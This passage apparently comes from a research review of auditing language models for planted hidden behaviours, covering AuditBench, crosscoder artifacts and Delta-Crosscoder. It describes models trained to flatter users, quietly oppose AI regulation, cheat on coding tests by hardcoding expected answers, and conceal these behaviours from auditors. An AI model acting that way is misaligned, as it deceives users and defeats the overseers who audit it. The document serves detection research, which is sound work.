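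In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly opposing AI regulation. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, by one of two methods, which gave 56 models in all. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind today's best, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

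The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. Labels of active SAE latents gave little benefit on any type of model.

SAE labels did help with the model that opposed AI regulation. On one version of that model, they drew the agent's attention to regulation and raised its successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, although three other tools reached 14 or 15. The agent made poor use of relevant labels for another model, which cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. One label described the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

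The way the behaviour was planted also affected which tools worked. On models trained on documents, tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against confessing was weaker, but lowered it by about four percentage points when that training was stronger. A result on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore not carry over to another, even in the same language model. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, citing *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which found that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations.

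### False "new" features in crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, usually a model before and after fine-tuning. Each latent has one activation but two decoder directions, one per model. If the original model's direction has zero length, the latent appears to be a feature that fine-tuning created.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty can produce this result as an artifact. Both follow from a penalty of λ × activation × (the sum of the two lengths).

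The first is shrinkage, which can make a concept look new in the chat model even though the original model has it. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the original, and its latent fires at 1. If the latent's direction for the original model has length b, that model's share of the loss is (0.1 − b)² + λb. This is smallest at b = 0.1 − λ/2, or at zero if λ is 0.2 or more. At λ = 0.2, the direction has length 0.9 for the chat model and 0 for the original.

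The second is decoupling, which can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with two directions of length one adds 2λ to the loss. Two separate latents, one for each model, add λ each, so the total is the same. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the separate ones look like one feature that disappeared and another that appeared.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with this penalty had 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. They checked how well each latent could explain the base model's activations, both the part the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. Most of the latents were not specific to the chat model.

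A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided both errors. It doesn't penalise length, and two separate latents take up two of its limited places, while a shared latent takes up one. When the half of its top 3,176 latents that looked most chat-specific was added to the original model's activations, it removed 50% of the difference in predictions at the start of a response. The other half removed only 6%. Nobody planted these features, so there is no answer key and the evidence comes from checks like this one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also treats crosscoder findings as leads that need rigorous validation.

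Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tested crosscoders on ten models with planted behaviours, including false beliefs about baking and a secret word. Their version reserves most of its latents for explaining how a model's activations differ before and after fine-tuning. For each model, they examined the three reserved latents that looked most specific to fine-tuning. They counted the test as a success if changing a latent changed the behaviour and the examples that activated it most strongly fitted what had been planted. Their crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for an earlier design and four or five for a BatchTopK crosscoder (the paper is inconsistent about the last figure).

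These successes are easier to recognize because the researchers knew what they were looking for. In a stricter test, GPT-5.2 had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from a latent's five strongest examples and two altered replies. It got a perfect score for the secret word but scored lower on a preference for cats that a model had learned from lists of numbers.

A null test compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every reserved latent had nearly equal lengths for the two copies, with one copy's share between 0.492 and 0.506. The test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations. Comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless text would better show whether the method finds behaviours that aren't there.

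Even then, the answer key might be incomplete. In models trained to give harmful advice, one latent controlled the harmful behaviour and another controlled how often the model refused requests. Nobody had intended to change refusals, so a strict comparison with the answer key would count the second latent as a false discovery despite its effect on the model.
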